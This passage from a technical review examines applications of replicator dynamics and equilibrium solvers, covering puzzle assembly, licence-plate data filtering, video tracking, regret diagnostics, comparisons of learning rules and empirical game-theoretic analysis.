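Khoroshiltseva and colleagues measured the share of pieces that end up in the right place. They made puzzles from images of random lines and from street maps, and cut them into squares with known orientation or into polygons and irregular pieces with unknown orientation:

| Pieces | Images | Game | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Random lines | 0.99 | 0.07 |
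| Squares | Maps | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Polygons | Random lines | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Polygons | Maps | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Irregular | Random lines | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Irregular | Maps | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The competing algorithms were designed for coloured pictures, so the gap between the last two columns is mostly due to a lack of clues they can use. To help them, Khoroshiltseva and colleagues drew each category of line in a different colour, but the square puzzles with random lines had only one category and so only one colour.

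The difference between rows is more informative, because the same solver places almost every piece in one puzzle and a fifth of the pieces in another. Khoroshiltseva and colleagues blame wrong choices early in the run, dense patches of lines, and empty regions. Empty regions are a problem because the published payoff formula deducts points for lines that do not continue between touching pieces. Two sides without lines therefore get the maximum score of 1, so any blank piece fits perfectly against any other. Irregular pieces are also difficult because their correct positions, unlike the polygons', may fall between points on the grid of allowed positions, in which case no strategy is exactly right.

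Some of the wrong solutions were also quite reasonable as equilibria. The lines continued from piece to piece, but the pieces did not form the original square, because the program had no information about the outline. The paper ends with a small puzzle of real fresco fragments, on which archaeologists had marked the patterns by hand. The game gave a plausible arrangement.

### Filtering artificial licence plates

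The most recent application is by Jalili Shani, Ahmadian and colleagues (2026), in *GERIS*. They use artificial images to train a program to read Iranian licence plates, and add random blur, glare, scratches and tilt to the images. Some combinations of these distortions make a plate unreadable, and such images harm the training. Each combination is a player, described by a list of numbers, and its two strategies are the labels "correct" and "corrupt". People label some of the combinations. Each of the others plays with its 40 nearest neighbours and earns the inverse of the distance to a neighbour if both choose the same label.

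On 2,000 combinations, averaged over 100 trials, the game reached an F-score of 79.7 per cent. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, reached 78.5, and two neural networks reached 77.3 and 76.5. The game's lead over naive Bayes is slightly smaller than the typical variation between trials. The game found 86 per cent of the corrupt combinations, but about 43 per cent of those it rejected were fine. It took 2.66 seconds, compared with 3.07 for naive Bayes and 1.80 for a random forest, and used about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 0.2 for the others. Its F-score stayed near 79 per cent when the labelled share of the data fell from 80 to 10 per cent.

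Jalili Shani and colleagues then filtered 50,000 combinations and trained a character reader on the remaining images. On real plates, it read 96.4 per cent of letters correctly, compared with 94.5 per cent after filtering with naive Bayes and 92.7 per cent without a filter. For digits, the figures were 96.6, 96.2 and 95.0 per cent.

This is the only one of these applications with a stated number of iterations, 20. That number, the 40 neighbours and the constant of almost exactly 1 that the program adds to the payoffs all came from a search for the settings with the best classification results. The search did not test whether the profile is an equilibrium. Twenty iterations may well be enough for the labels to settle even if the probabilities are still changing. The payoffs are not symmetric, because one combination can be among another's 40 nearest neighbours but not vice versa. There is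 therefore no potential function to guarantee convergence, although lasting cycles are unlikely with two classes and positive weights.

### Following people in video

Dagnew, Coppi and colleagues (2018), in *A Graph Transduction Game for Multi-target Tracking*, treated each image of a person cut from a video as a player and the three to five people being tracked as the strategies. If two images choose the same person, each receives a payoff equal to their similarity in colour, position and shading. With five labelled frames, the F-scores on three sets of surveillance videos were 0.99, 0.96 and 0.92.

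They also compared the game with earlier trackers by following one person at a time. The best rival had a higher F-score on two of the three sets, at 0.96 against 0.92 and 0.95 against 0.91, while the game had the higher score on the third, at 0.93 against 0.84. They concluded that the game outperforms the earlier trackers, but their figures support this on only one set. The game also had the advantage of using the entire video at once, while the rivals processed one frame after another.

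### Separating a bad game from a bad run

None of these six papers reports the regret of its final profiles. Without it, a low score could mean that the solver failed to find an equilibrium or that the equilibrium it found is a wrong answer, and a high score does not show that the solver found one. Any of these experiments could have measured regret with little extra work.

On benchmarks, where the correct answers are known, the user can run a second test by entering those answers into the game as a profile and computing its regret. Suppose a data point has 20 equally similar neighbours, 8 from its own class and 12 from one other class. If everyone plays their true class, this point gains by switching to the other class, so the correct labelling is not an equilibrium and no exact solver could return it. The more points like this there are, the more of the error comes from the payoffs rather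 than the solver.

If the game is symmetric, the potential $W$ provides a third test. If the correct answers have a higher $W$ than the profile the run found, the solver missed a better solution, and another starting point might help. If the profile found has the higher $W$, a better solver would probably not improve the score. For the jigsaw maps, this test would show whether the early wrong choices or the blank regions caused more errors.

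### Comparisons on the games themselves

Li and colleagues compared equilibrium finders directly, and they remark that such experiments are rare even for two players. All their tests use two-player games. They drew random games with 10, 100 and 1,000 strategies per player, some zero-sum and some with independent payoffs, and added nine types of structured game from GAMUT, a standard collection of test games from economics and computer science.

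Support enumeration, one of the alternatives that Erdem and Pelillo name, was fast on random games with 10 strategies but ran out of time on everything else. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classical method that moves from one corner of a polyhedron to the next, often failed because of numerical overflow, even on games with 10 strategies. Overflow still occurred with 128-bit numbers. Li and colleagues consider neither method practical for large games, although they tested only one implementation of Lemke–Howson.

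They also tested five learning rules. None is called replicator dynamics, but three are closely related to it. Hedge and one version of multiplicative weights are the exponential update. The other version of multiplicative weights, in its usual form, is the linear approximation to that update, and at their step size of 0.5 it equals the ratio update after adding 2 to every payoff. The last two rules are fictitious play and regret matching, which plays each strategy in proportion to how much more it would have earned so far than the player did.

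Four findings bear on replicator dynamics:

- On most of the structured games the rules converged to a pure equilibrium, and they did better there than on random games.
- The hardest case was a structured game with 1,000 strategies and probably no pure equilibrium, where the rules struggled to bring regret down to 0.001.
- The average over all rounds had lower regret than the final profile, but in random games with independent payoffs the two were close.
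- In those random games, the average had about ten times as much regret as in random zero-sum games, where theory guarantees that it converges.

The ranking reverses for another measure, which is how much less the worst strategy in use earns than the best one. In random games with independent payoffs, the final profile tended to do better than the average on this measure. The average keeps some probability on every strategy that the run tried and abandoned, and a single bad strategy is enough to make the gap large.

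In random zero-sum games, the final profiles of Hedge and regret matching had much lower regret than those of the other rules. Hedge's apparent advantage came mostly from its starting point, the even mixture, which already has low regret in large random games. Li and colleagues gave Hedge a step size of $\ln 2$ divided by the number of rounds $T$. With payoffs that vary by at most 1, the accumulated payoffs of two strategies differ by at most $T$, so the odds between them change by at most a factor of 2 during the entire run. Hedge therefore hardly left the even mixture. When Li and colleagues raised the step size to 0.5, Hedge did about as well as the equivalent version of multiplicative weights.

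Every rule ran for the same fixed number of iterations, so the results can't rank the rules by speed. Li and colleagues compared algorithms only within each group, so the results also can't show whether learning rules beat algorithms with a guaranteed regret. Few such guarantees exist for more than two players. The only polynomial-time algorithm they list for games with many players is for polymatrix games, and it guarantees a regret of just over 1/2 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The even mixture in the coordination game has a regret of 1/8 on that scale, which is already within this guarantee.

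The other timings mentioned earlier do not compare replicator dynamics with fictitious play or regret matching in games with many players. Rota Bulò and colleagues compared two dynamics for a single population, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's ten-thousandfold speedup is between two implementations of the same method. The case for choosing replicator dynamics over these alternatives therefore rests more on its simplicity than on measured results.

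### Games built from simulations

Replicator dynamics has a longer record in empirical game-theoretic analysis, where researchers estimate payoffs by simulating the players. Wellman and colleagues trace the method to work around 2000 on auctions and automated pricing. In 2002, Walsh and colleagues at IBM studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and used replicator dynamics prominently in their analysis.

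Much of this research uses the dynamics to describe behaviour as well as to find equilibria. In 2005 Phelps and colleagues compared two designs for a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers, by modelling how a population of traders would change its strategies. In later work they measured a strategy's worth by the size of its basin, which is the share of starting mixtures that lead to it. In the one-population coordination game, for example, A has a basin of 2/3 and B a basin of 1/3. A solver that returns one exact equilibrium does not give basin sizes. Other groups applied evolutionary analysis to poker and to trading strategies, and researchers at DeepMind used empirical games to evaluate programs for Go and StarCraft.

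Low regret means less in these games than in a game with a complete payoff table, because the simulated game normally contains only some of the possible strategies. If an analyst simulates rock-paper-scissors with only rock and paper, replicator dynamics quickly finds the equilibrium where both players choose paper, which has zero regret in the simulated game. But in the full game, either player could gain 1 by switching to scissors.

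The double oracle method handles this by solving the small game, adding each player's best response from the full game, and repeating. Policy-space response oracles, a widely used extension, finds these best responses by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues note that any equilibrium solver can be used on the small game and give fictitious play and regret matching as examples. Replicator dynamics can be used too, but it matters whether the program passes on the last profile or the time average. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the second round adds scissors, and the game then has only a mixed equilibrium, which the replicator equation circles. If the program passes on the last profile, it may look for a best response to a mixture of mostly rock. The time average would already be close to the even mixture, so the program would find that no strategy is missing.
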